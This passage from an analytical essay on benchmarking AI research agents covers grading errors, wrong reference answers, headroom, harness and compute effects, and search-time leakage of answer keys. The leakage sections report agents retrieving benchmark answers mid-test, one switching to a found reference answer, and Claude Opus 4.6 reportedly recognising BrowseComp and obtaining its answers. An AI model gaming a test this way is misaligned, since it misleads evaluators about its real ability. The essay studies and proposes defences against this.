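| Choosing one of several conflicting sources without saying so | 18% | 14% |
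| Answering for the wrong scope | 15% | 12% |
| Not finding an available source | 14% | 12% |

At face value, this is strong support. GPT-5.5, the best model, scored 33.4%, losing about 67 points. If missing sources caused 14% of that loss, perfect retrieval would raise its score by only about nine points, to 43%.

The scores on retrieval cells suggest that agents can't reliably find and read the right document. These cells ask for a number that a company has usually published, with no calculation, but GPT-5.5 still scored only 37.8% on them. All nine models averaged 32.8% on retrieval cells and 26.1% on derivation cells, which require calculation. That gap should be much wider if agents could find and read documents reliably.

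| Model | Overall | Retrieval | Derivation | Calibration | Reasoning | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.4% | 37.8% | 32.6% | 34.2% | 32.4% | 41.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.8% | 36.5% | 31.0% | 31.1% | 31.6% | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.7% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 29.8% | 27.9% | 40.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | 28.2% | 34.2% | 27.1% | 29.6% | 26.7% | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.0% | 33.8% | 26.9% | 28.9% | 26.8% | 27.3 |
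| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.7% | 33.7% | 26.8% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 39.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 26.5% | 32.3% | 25.3% | 27.0% | 25.8% | 37.2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 24.1% | 28.6% | 22.9% | 24.7% | 23.7% | 40.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16.8% | 26.2% | 15.4% | 16.4% | 15.1% | 27.3 |

The retrieval scores are also lower than the scoring rule would suggest. By default, a number with the right sign but the wrong size earns half credit. A figure such as the number of cars a company delivered is always positive, so almost any guess should earn 50%. Either agents left many cells empty, or the grader was stricter than the published rule, or many of these cells had "not available" or a range as the reference answer. The failure labels don't show which, because Xie and colleagues don't break them down by kind of question. Only one cell in eight is a retrieval cell, so agents could fail most of them for lack of a source without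 raising the overall share of such failures much above 12%.

The agents also searched very little. Each task allowed 200 tool calls, or about three per cell, and 30 minutes, or 28 seconds per cell, but the models averaged only 25 to 42 calls, about one for every two cells. The reference answers for a task draw on 22 different pages on average, and an agent usually has to search for a page before opening it. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 25 calls, so it can't have read many more than 22 pages even if it never searched. An agent that stops reading too soon may therefore seem to reason badly when it actually has too little evidence for its calculations.

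More searching alone would probably not fix this. Opus 4.7 came second with the fewest calls, while MiniMax M2.7 made 41 and came second to last. The limits don't rule out high scores either. With the same grid and half hour, the nine models averaged 83% on the easiest task, about luxury goods, and 15% on the hardest, about companies that invest in mortgages. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to disclosure, since luxury companies publish plenty of uniform filings and mortgage investors don't.

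Among the failures Xie and colleagues labeled, wrong calculations and unjustified precision were more common than missing sources. This is the best-supported conclusion, and it is narrower than the one they draw. It leaves open whether agents would do well if they had the right documents. The direct way to find out is to give them those documents, as researchers have done for BrowseComp and SEAL-HARD, but Xie and colleagues report no such test for DEEPWEB-BENCH.

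### How well DEEPWEB-BENCH ranks models

DEEPWEB-BENCH separates some models poorly despite its low scores. Five of the nine scored between 26% and 29%. Most tasks average between 20% and 35%, so a plausible standard deviation for a model's scores on individual tasks is 12 points. If two models' scores on the same tasks also have a correlation of 0.61, the average that Xie and colleagues found for rankings of tasks, the difference between two overall scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The five models span 2.1 points, or about two standard errors, which isn't much more than chance would produce among five equally good models. Kimi K2.6, at 16.8%, is clearly behind.

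GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is 1.5 points, or about 1.4 standard errors on the same assumption. GPT-5.5 also graded the answers, and giving its own answers half a point too much on two of a task's 64 cells would account for the whole lead. Xie and colleagues checked the grader against two people on 200 cells and found substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They also note that GPT-5.5 didn't come first on every task. Neither check can rule out a bias this small. Doing so would require comparing the grader's errors on GPT-5.5's answers with its errors on other models' answers. GPT-5.5 also ran in a different harness, OpenAI's Codex, while the other eight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

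Rankings also varied widely between tasks. Kimi K2.6 came last overall but scored 90% on one task. Xie and colleagues compared the nine models' rankings across pairs of tasks and found that in 10% of pairs, models that ranked higher on one task tended to rank lower on the other. A firm choosing a model for a single industry should therefore look at the tasks closest to its own work. The published scores also don't cover models released since, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

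### Research reports graded by rubric

Many research requests call for a report, which can't be graded by matching it to a reference table. Some benchmarks instead use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one at a time. DRACO has 100 tasks based on people's requests to Perplexity's research agent, and experts wrote its rubrics to cover accuracy, completeness and objectivity. DeepResearch Bench II bases its tasks and criteria on investigative reports by experts. Mind2Web 2 has 130 long search tasks, and an agent judges the answers and can check whether the cited sources support them.

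These tests are much closer to what people ask for than a grid of 64 cells or an inverted puzzle about a research boat. They can reward a useful explanation or a sensible choice of what to include, which exact-match scoring cannot. But someone has to decide what a good report contains and how much each criterion should count, and reasonable experts will differ. Xie and colleagues rejected a single overall score from a model judge because earlier studies had found that such scores vary noticeably with the judge. Rubrics reduce this problem by splitting the judgment into smaller ones, but checking whether a report "identifies the main risks" still requires more judgment than checking for "4.27 million cars, within 10%".

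The difference is one of degree, since WideSearch and DEEPWEB-BENCH also use language models to compare cells. Judges have little to disagree about when cells have definite contents. When Wong and colleagues tried four judges on WideSearch answers, each agreed with people between 97.8% and 98.3% of the time.

Systems can also approach the maximum score on some of a rubric's criteria sooner than on others. *DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems on 150 tasks drawn from trending topics, such as listing the Chinese universities in a world ranking and analyzing their strengths. All 17 scored between 92% and 99% for following instructions, so that criterion hardly separates them, but their scores for factual accuracy ranged from 61% to 84%. Averaging the two scores would hide most of the difference that matters to a reader. Accuracy is also harder to grade, because the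 judge, Gemini 3 Flash, has to search the web to verify each claim. If it fails to find a source that a stronger system found, it may mark a true statement as false.

Scores graded by rubric also depend on the harness. On 24 tasks from *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of professional research, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 11.7 points higher in LangChain's Open Deep Research harness than in the benchmark's own, enough to overtake OpenAI's o3 Deep Research.

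## Wrong and leaked reference answers

If a reference answer is wrong, the grader rejects correct responses to that question, so even a perfect system scores below 100%. Leaked reference answers inflate scores, because a system that finds or remembers them scores higher without any gain in skill.

### What a few wrong answers do to a high score

Suppose 3% of a test's reference answers are wrong, and a system never happens to match them. A system that truly gets a share t of all questions right then scores

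score = 0.97 × t.

| Truly right | Score | Share of answers marked wrong that are really right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 3% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 21% |
| 97% | 94.1% | 49% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 75% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

The ceiling is 97%. When a system scores near it, a developer who studies the system's failures will spend most of the time on questions where nothing in the system needs fixing.

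The faulty questions narrow the gap between the last two imperfect systems only slightly, from 2 points to 1.94. But they make the gap harder to confirm from total scores, because the variance is larger at 94% and 96% than at 97% and 99%. The number of questions needed for the expected gap to reach 95% confidence rises from about 375 to about 960. If an evaluator compares the systems question by question, about 390 are enough, because both systems fail the faulty questions and those failures cancel out.

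A score above 97% on this test would be a warning sign, because a system can exceed that ceiling only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the references. It may have read the same misleading page as the question writer, or it may have seen the answer key. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, a 2025 audit of older question-answering sets, quotes a question about when Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, for which the reference answer is 1984. That was the year of his debut, and the audit gives 1995 as the correct answer, though the question is also ambiguous because he returned again in 2001. A strong search agent that answered "1984" would be worth investigating.

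### How many of SimpleQA's answers are wrong

OpenAI estimated SimpleQA's error rate by having a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. This person disagreed with the reference answer on 5.6% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that half were mistakes by the third person or the grader. The other half, 2.8% of the sample, came from real problems such as ambiguous wording or websites that contradicted each other. OpenAI rounded this to 3%.

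With 28 faulty questions in a sample of 1,000, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 1.9% to 4.0%, which puts the ceiling on accuracy between 96% and 98%. DeepSeek's 97.1% with search falls within that range, so it isn't evidence of cheating. The true error rate could lie outside the interval, because all three people may have relied on the same mistaken page and agreed on a wrong answer. A system can also sometimes score above the ceiling by giving the expected answer to an ambiguous question.

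Google's researchers checked the questions more thoroughly when they made SimpleQA Verified. The table shows the set's size and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score after each stage of the reduction from 4,326 questions to 1,000.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
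| Respect publishers' limits on AI use | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and kinds of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Resolve conflicting sources, answers other than numbers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numbers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that leading models all got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Haas and colleagues removed 3,326 questions, most of them for reasons unrelated to errors. They removed 145 because sources conflicted, which is 12% of the 1,218 questions checked at that point and four times OpenAI's estimate. The two figures measure different things, though, because Haas and colleagues removed questions whenever sources disagreed too much, even if the reference answer might have been right. When choosing among similar questions, they also preferred ones that three models had failed, which favors faulty questions.

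Changing how the grader treated numbers raised Gemini's score by 1.9 points, with no change to the questions. The original grader rejected an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the reference was 2,111,578. The new one accepts answers within about 5% of the reference. That tolerance is sensible if the aim is to test knowledge of the castle's popularity, but the question asked for the exact number.

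The corrected test also favors some models over others. From the original test to the corrected one, GPT-4o's score fell by 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4's by 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 4.4, while o4-mini's rose by 2.9. Haas and colleagues used three models to pick hard questions, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier relative of the two Claude models. That selection, rather than the corrections, probably caused at least part of the drop in the GPT-4o and Claude scores.

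### Audits of GAIA and agent tests

The evidence about GAIA's reference answers is more scattered. On the dataset's Hugging Face discussion page, users have opened at least five threads reporting wrong reference answers to the public questions, though some of these reports may be mistaken. *OWL* (2025), a paper about a system of cooperating agents, attributes five of the system's GAIA failures, or 9.6%, to ambiguity in the language or the question, which implies about 52 failures in all. If the five came from the 165 public questions, at least 3% of those questions are ambiguous.

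The reference answers to GAIA's hidden questions can't be much worse. The top system on the leaderboard matched 93.36% of them, so at most about 6.6% are wrong, unless some of the answers it matched were also wrong.

Tests that grade an agent's actions can have far more errors. τ-bench tests whether an agent can handle customer service requests, such as changing an airline booking. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), an earlier audit found wrong references or ambiguous instructions in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. That paper used only the other 26. This removed the known errors, but nearly halving the test raised the standard error of a score by about 39%.

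Grading mistakes can also raise scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent returning empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench. A grader should pass an agent if and only if the agent completed the task, and running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to check this.

Correcting a grader's mistakes by hand can bias scores upward if reviewers only look at failures. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes a review of 165 tasks on simulated websites. Reviewers changed a failure to a pass if, for example, the agent gave the right answer in another format, added harmless text, or listed items in a different order when the task didn't specify one. They required evidence from the website or the final answer, and sent unclear cases to a second reviewer. Although careful, these rules can only raise a score.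 The results also include corrected outcomes for four setups with GPT-5.5 but only the original outcomes for six others, so comparing corrected scores with uncorrected ones would favor GPT-5.5.

### Two ways for answers to leak

Leakage means benchmark questions and their answers appear in a model's training data or on pages that a search agent can open. If the answers are in the training data, the model may have memorized them, which can raise its score with or without search. Outsiders can rarely check this because developers seldom publish their training data. A search agent can also find the answers during the test, even if its model predates the benchmark. This kind of leakage is easier to measure because the agent's logs show which pages it retrieved.

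Training data can pick up test questions by accident. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a company paper about an office agent called Leni, compared 30,104 messages from the product's users with 365 benchmark questions. Four messages were nearly word-for-word copies of test questions, because staff had typed them in while testing the product. The company says it excludes staff accounts from training.

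### Measuring leakage during search

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, made the first systematic measurement of leakage in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, and counted a question as leaked if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face.

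| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| GPQA | 2.3% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| SimpleQA | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The researchers put this at about 3% of questions. That fits Humanity's Last Exam, but the rate for SimpleQA is only a third as high, and the rate across all runs is 2.1%.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on leaked questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research's was 20 points higher. In one record, the agent worked out its own answer, then switched to the reference answer after finding it. Because the leaked questions might also have been easier, Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%.

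If that means 15 percentage points, the copies on Hugging Face raised total scores by about 0.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam and less than 0.2 points on SimpleQA. Ordinary searching added far more, as Sonar Deep Research's score roughly tripled on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled on SimpleQA with search turned on.

The study may have missed a lot of leakage, because it only recognized copies on Hugging Face with the benchmark's name in the address. Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell again, which suggests that answers had spread to other sites. The drop could also mean that newer pages contained useful information, and the date filter was imperfect. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the measured leakage rate depends heavily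 on the search tool.

A later study looked for leaked answers on any site. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested agents on six sets of medical questions, which exam-preparation sites often copy. They distinguished a web address that merely suggests a benchmark from a page with the question and from a page with both question and answer. Only the last helped consistently. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, an agent's provisional answer was right 8% of the time just before it found such a page and 90% just after. (A missing provisional answer counted as wrong, which makes the first figure look worse.)

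The rate of leakage can be very high while its effect is small. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. A leaked answer can only help on a question that the system would otherwise get wrong, so if a system finds leaked answers to a share L of the questions and would have answered a share t correctly anyway, the gain is at most about

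L × (1 − t).

For Gemini this is 0.60 × 0.03, or 1.8 points, close to the two points observed.

The gain from leaked answers can be larger when a test is widely copied and still difficult. Alibaba's Tongyi agent found leaked answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams. The agent scored 72.5% without search, so by the formula the leaks could add up to 6.7 points. Leaving out the leaked questions lowers its score with search from 87.3% to about 85%, which suggests the real effect was closer to two or three points.

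Wang and colleagues report that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where no suspicious web address turned up. The agent found an actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points to its overall score. Scores on questions with and without suspicious addresses also differed by only about 1.2 standard errors, so the 4% could easily be due to chance.

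### Corrections to Claude Opus 4.6's scores

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after improving its method of detecting leaked answers. In the single-agent test, Anthropic found three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

For several agents working together, Anthropic found 11 questions affected by leaked answers. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by 0.87 points instead of 0.24, so a rerun gives a fairer estimate of how much leakage added.

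These corrections cover only what the earlier method missed, so they don't show how high the scores would have been if Anthropic had never looked for leaks. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.6 had recognized the test as BrowseComp and obtained the benchmark's answers.

Leni's developers made a similar check on GAIA, because its answers are public and a search agent might find them. Of 803 runs, 25 contained the address of a page known to hold GAIA questions, usually in a list of search results that the agent didn't open. Seven of these runs counted toward the final score, and all seven were correct. Treating them as failures would lower the score from 75.2% to 70.9%. But an agent that gets three-quarters of questions right would probably have answered about five of the seven correctly anyway, so a drop of about one point is a better estimate.

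### What the remedies prevent and cost

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking websites | Opening known copies of the answers | Misses unknown copies and may hide useful pages |
| Reviewing transcripts | Giving credit for copied answers | Requires full records, and reviewers miss some cases |
| Freezing the documents | Finding new copies on the live web | Loses some questions and much of the web |
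| Hiding the answers | Copying or memorizing them | Outsiders can't check them for errors |
| Writing fresh questions | Both kinds of leakage, until copies spread | Takes hours per question |
| Using answers that change | Old copies remaining useful | Builders must keep updating the references |

Blocking websites is the easiest of these, but it works only until someone posts another copy. The official datasets for Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA had restricted access, yet Han and colleagues found unrestricted copies that other users had uploaded. Some of these users had also removed the canary string, a distinctive piece of text included so that AI developers can find a benchmark and exclude it from training data.

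Transcript review catches some of what a blocklist misses. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic used a blocklist, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript, and had people check the ones it flagged. Wang and colleagues compared their automated reviewer with human labels on one set of questions and found that it caught 83% of the leaked answers with no false alarms. But outsiders often see only a commercial research agent's final report and list of sources, so only the developer can review the transcripts.

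Frozen collections such as BrowseComp-Plus let every system search the same pages, but they don't remove answers that a model learned in training. The builders also have to check the collection for leaked answers. A commercial agent from Valyu, which seems to search mainly curated sources, found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from medical research articles, its leakage rate was 78%, because those articles were among its sources.

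Hiding the answers protects against both kinds of leakage, although too few benchmarks are private to show whether private tests stay useful longer. It also prevents people outside the team from finding wrong answers. Users could see and report errors in the answers to GAIA's public questions, but they can't do this for the hidden ones. An independent reviewer could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of the hidden answers without publishing them.

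Writing new questions is the most thorough remedy, but it also takes the most work. At GAIA's two hours per question, replacing all 466 would take more than 900 hours. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) tried to avoid that work by having a language model write three variations on each of GAIA's 165 public questions. An agent called Co-Sight attempted each variation three times, and its most common answer became the reference. Removing questions without a meaningful answer left 378, but the paper does not treat their references as reliable. This method avoids leaked answers but can introduce wrong ones. If Co-Sight were right on 80% of the questions, a perfect system would score only about 80%, and an agent better than Co-Sight would lose points wherever it answered correctly and Co-Sight had not.

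Questions about changing facts involve a similar trade-off. A leaked copy of last year's answers soon becomes outdated, but so does the official answer key if nobody updates it. For questions that rely on web pages, Mialon and colleagues instead recommend specifying the page's date or version, which keeps the reference answer correct, along with any leaked copies.

The best remedy for wrong reference answers is to check the answer key when a strong system disagrees with it. The University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes this as "audit, then score". Reviewers should also check a random sample of the answers marked correct for every system in the comparison, because checking only disagreements finds only the mistakes that lower scores.

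### Can leakage explain saturation?

On the evidence so far, leakage during search is too small to explain how these tests became saturated. The best single-agent score on BrowseComp rose from 51.5% to 92.1%. Leaked answers alone could raise a system's score that much only if it found them for about 84% of the questions. Anthropic's corrections involved 3 of the 1,266 questions for a single agent and 11 for several agents. Even if many cases went undetected and other developers look less carefully, most of the rise must have another cause.

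Leakage into training data is harder to rule out, but it is an unlikely explanation for the scores on SimpleQA and GAIA. SimpleQA's answers have been public since 2024, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 28.0% from memory in 2026, so it can't have memorized the answer key. On GAIA, the highest scores are on the questions whose answers have never been public. BrowseComp has no such check, because anyone determined to get its answers can. A hidden set of similar questions would be valuable.

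Leakage can still decide which system comes first. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 on BrowseComp by about nine questions, and Anthropic's second search for leaks found 11 affected questions in a single set of results. Most of those answers were still correct after a rerun, but a developer that skipped the search or the rerun could gain or lose a place in the ranking. Developers who report scores this close should say which sites they blocked, how they reviewed the transcripts, and what they scored before and after these steps.

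## How much headroom a benchmark has

*Headroom* is a benchmark's ceiling minus the best current score. If errors in the reference answers and the grader lower the ceiling to 97% and the best score is 94%, the benchmark has three points of headroom, even though the best system is six points short of 100%.

Few benchmark builders have measured their benchmark's ceiling, so people usually estimate headroom by subtracting the best score from 100, comparing the best score with a human score, or counting the questions that are still too hard for the best model. These estimates can differ widely.

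### Upper and lower limits

A benchmark's headroom is at most 100 minus the best system's score. A human score can set a minimum for the headroom. If people score 68% on a test, its reference answers and grader must allow a score of about 68%, so a system that scores 39% has at least 29 points to gain. If people score lower than the best system, their score doesn't show how much headroom is left.

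| Test | Best score | Points to 100% | Points to people's score | Possible headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, with search | 97.1% | 2.9 | −2.7 | 0 to 2.9 |
| GAIA, hidden questions | 93.4% | 6.6 | −1.4 | 0 to 6.6 |
| SEAL-HARD | 63.8% | 36.2 | −25.0 | 0 to 36.2 |
| BrowseComp, visual version | 39.1% | 60.9 | 28.9 | 28.9 to 60.9 |
| WideSearch, complete tables | 22.0% | 78.0 | −2.0 | 0 to 78.0 |

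Evidence about faulty questions can narrow these ranges. OpenAI's error estimate for SimpleQA puts the ceiling between 96% and 98%, which leaves at most about one point of headroom.

A human baseline also depends on who took the test and how they worked. On WideSearch, the best system has just passed one person working alone, but according to the benchmark's builders, it scores almost 80 points below several people who check each other's work.

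BrowseComp has between zero and 6.7 points of headroom. The best result that Steel.dev lists is 93.3%, by a team of agents that therefore missed only about 85 of the 1,266 questions. Students who checked 1,005 of the questions for BrowseComp-Plus rejected 175, mostly for lack of evidence, so the team must have given the reference answer to at least 90 of the rejected ones. Unless it found leaked answers, at least half of the rejected questions were answerable.

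### GIM: nearly level with people, far from full marks

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta on which the measures differ sharply. Its 820 problems require several kinds of reasoning at once but little specialized knowledge. In one, a historian has a letter dated 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead has a ZIP code, but the United States didn't introduce ZIP codes until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened.

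The researchers used an item response model to place AI systems and problems on the same scale. They also tested people who could use any tools, including language models.

| Yardstick | Best model | Comparison | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks on every problem | 39% | 100% | 61 points |
| Average person using AI | 1.63 | 0.13 | none |
| Top people using AI | 1.63 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Difficulty of the middle 90% of problems | 1.63 | −3.3 to 10.3 | many problems above the model |

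Measured against the top group of people, the benchmark has almost no headroom left. On a typical problem, an extra 0.10 of ability would raise an expected score of 50% to about 52.5%. Even that gap may not be real, because the top group is the 15 people with the highest estimated ability out of nearly 200, and each gave only about 15 usable answers, so some of them were selected partly by luck. People also had only about 15 minutes per problem, which Patel and colleagues consider too short for most of them to consult a model and check its work. Their score isn't a fixed target either, because they were using AI and should score higher as models improve.

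The distribution of difficulty suggests that models have plenty of room to improve. If the difficulties followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the problems would have a difficulty above the best model's ability. The true share is probably no more than about 60%, since that model got full marks on 39%. Patel and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is far from saturated.

That conclusion is probably right, but this measure has weaknesses too. It counts a problem as harder than the model whenever the model's expected score is below half, so it includes faulty problems as well as hard ones. Very high difficulties can also mislead. Suppose the best model scores 10% on a problem. That score gives a difficulty of 3.8 if the problem's discrimination is 1, and 10.4 if it is 0.25. A difficulty of 10 may therefore belong to a problem on which ability makes little difference to the score, so someone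 should read such problems before counting them as headroom.

The scoring also adds some false headroom. The grader multiplies each mark by its own confidence, so a perfect answer graded with 95% confidence earns only 0.95 and doesn't count toward the 39%.

### Why a low score is not enough

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call their test of professional and technical work a "true frontier-level benchmark" because the best model scores only 12%. A low score can also come from tight limits, a poor harness, harsh scoring or wrong reference answers, though the test may well be that hard.

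Suppose a system could answer 80% of a test's questions under good conditions. The limits cut off 30% of its runs, the harness breaks 10% of the rest, and 10% of the reference answers are wrong. If these problems occur independently, the system scores

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 45%.

The system scores 55 points below full marks. Better limits and a better harness would recover 27 of those points, and another 18 require a better model. No system can earn the remaining 10, which are lost to wrong reference answers.

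A builder can check for each of these causes before publishing. The easiest check is to raise the budget and see whether scores change. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Models completed one hacking exercise, which would take an expert about 20 hours, only with at least 30 million tokens. With a 10-million-token limit, every model would have scored zero on that exercise if only finishing it earned credit. On HealthBench, every model's score leveled off within its usual budget, so tight limits don't explain the scores there. Raising the limit also won't help agents that stop before reaching it, as they did on DEEPWEB-BENCH.

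Running the same models in another harness shows whether the software is limiting their scores, as it did on GAIA. The new harness should be general-purpose, because a hand-made one can remove a test's headroom without showing that the model has the ability the test is meant to measure. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

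Experts can check whether the questions are solvable by trying a sample without seeing the answers. If they reach the reference answer on 45 of 50 questions, the 95% interval for the solvable share is about 79% to 96%. This is enough to show that a test with a best score of 35% has at least 44 points of headroom. If the best score is 90%, the sample can't show whether any headroom remains, because the solvable share could be above or below 90%.

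Repeated runs show whether a low score reflects inability or unreliability. One system might answer the same 20% of questions correctly every time, while another has a 20% chance of answering each question correctly. Both score 20% on average, but after five runs the first has still answered only those 20% correctly, while the second has answered about 67% correctly at least once. The second system already has most of the skills it needs, so its score could rise quickly as it becomes more reliable.

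Repeated attempts can also expose technical failures. On GIM, 2.3% of GPT-5.4's attempts at its highest reasoning setting failed for technical reasons, which pulled its average score below that of the next-highest setting. When Patel and colleagues treated the failed attempts as missing data instead of wrong answers, the highest setting scored higher.

Reviewers should read the questions that every system fails, because faulty questions are more common among them. If no system can answer 200 of a test's 1,000 questions, and reviewers read 50 of the 200 and find 20 faulty, then the full 200 probably contain between 55 and 108 faulty questions. That puts the ceiling at about 89% to 94%, if the other 800 are sound. Reading 50 questions from the whole test would give a much less precise estimate. If four of those were faulty, the ceiling could be between about 81% and 97%.

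A benchmark with strict scoring needs the same answers regraded with partial credit, to show how much of its headroom comes from the scoring rule. On WideSearch, partial credit raises GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 21% to 84%, so most of the apparent headroom came from the all-or-nothing rule.

### One model, two harnesses: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. It is the clearest recent case of a harness changing a leading model's score, though it doesn't involve web search. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score for the model of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

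The standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
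|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The test has 37 points of headroom in one harness and practically none in the other. ARC Prize considers both results valid because the standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both, with labels.

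A comparison can mislead without the labels. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and mentions the special harness only in a footnote. In the standard harness, Astra's lead is 32.5 points instead of almost 70. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, says Opus 5 reached 99.95% in the Strands harness. If that result holds on the same hidden games, the test can no longer separate the two models when each has a suitable harness.

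People can solve all of the games, but the human baseline for each level is a number of actions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median among those who completed the level. This leaves out people who gave up or failed, so the baseline is harder to beat than the average player. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

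### Scores against compute

Reports should state the test-time compute behind each score because the same model can score very differently with different compute budgets. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, considers a score at one fixed budget sufficient for most purposes if the model's results level off at a fairly low budget. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

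OpenRouter's results for Claude Opus 5 on DeepSearchQA show how far a score can be from leveling off. Raising the limit from one turn to five multiplied the model's odds of a correct answer by 2.6, and raising it to 25 multiplied them by another 2.4. If a further fivefold increase, to 125 turns, also multiplied the odds by 2.4, the score would rise from 77% to about 89%. The 25-turn limit would then account for about half of the gap between 77% and a perfect score. The actual gain could be smaller, since some questions may be faulty or too hard for the model.

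In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Noam Brown proposed replacing single scores with curves that plot performance against compute. Brown argued that single numbers hide trends in capability and safety, because longer reasoning and teams of agents keep raising performance. The proposal also covers the frameworks developers use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

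McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) make a similar recommendation in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* and add that evaluators should compare models at matched budgets. They found that repeated submissions helped on most benchmarks, while the value of larger token budgets and parallel attempts varied by benchmark. One curve may therefore not be enough, because a model can spend the same number of tokens on one long attempt or several short ones.

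The token budget can even change how fast progress appears to be. AISI measures cybersecurity tasks by how long they take a person, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

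A curve needs a sensible measure of compute, and the name of a reasoning setting is a poor one. In the ARC-AGI-3 results with the adapter, total cost fell with every increase in reasoning effort, from about $23,500 with no reasoning to $17,300 at the maximum, probably because Astra needed fewer moves when it thought more about each one. Plotting score against effort instead of cost would make better results appear to require more compute and hide the fact that the weakest setting was also the most expensive.

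Published BrowseComp scores rarely allow a comparison of models at equal token use. OpenAI reports the highest score each model reached at any effort level, without the number of tokens it used. Steel.dev gives a limit of 10 million tokens for Opus 5's 90.8%, but not the number it used. These figures therefore don't show whether Astra's 0.7-point lead came from a better model or a longer search.

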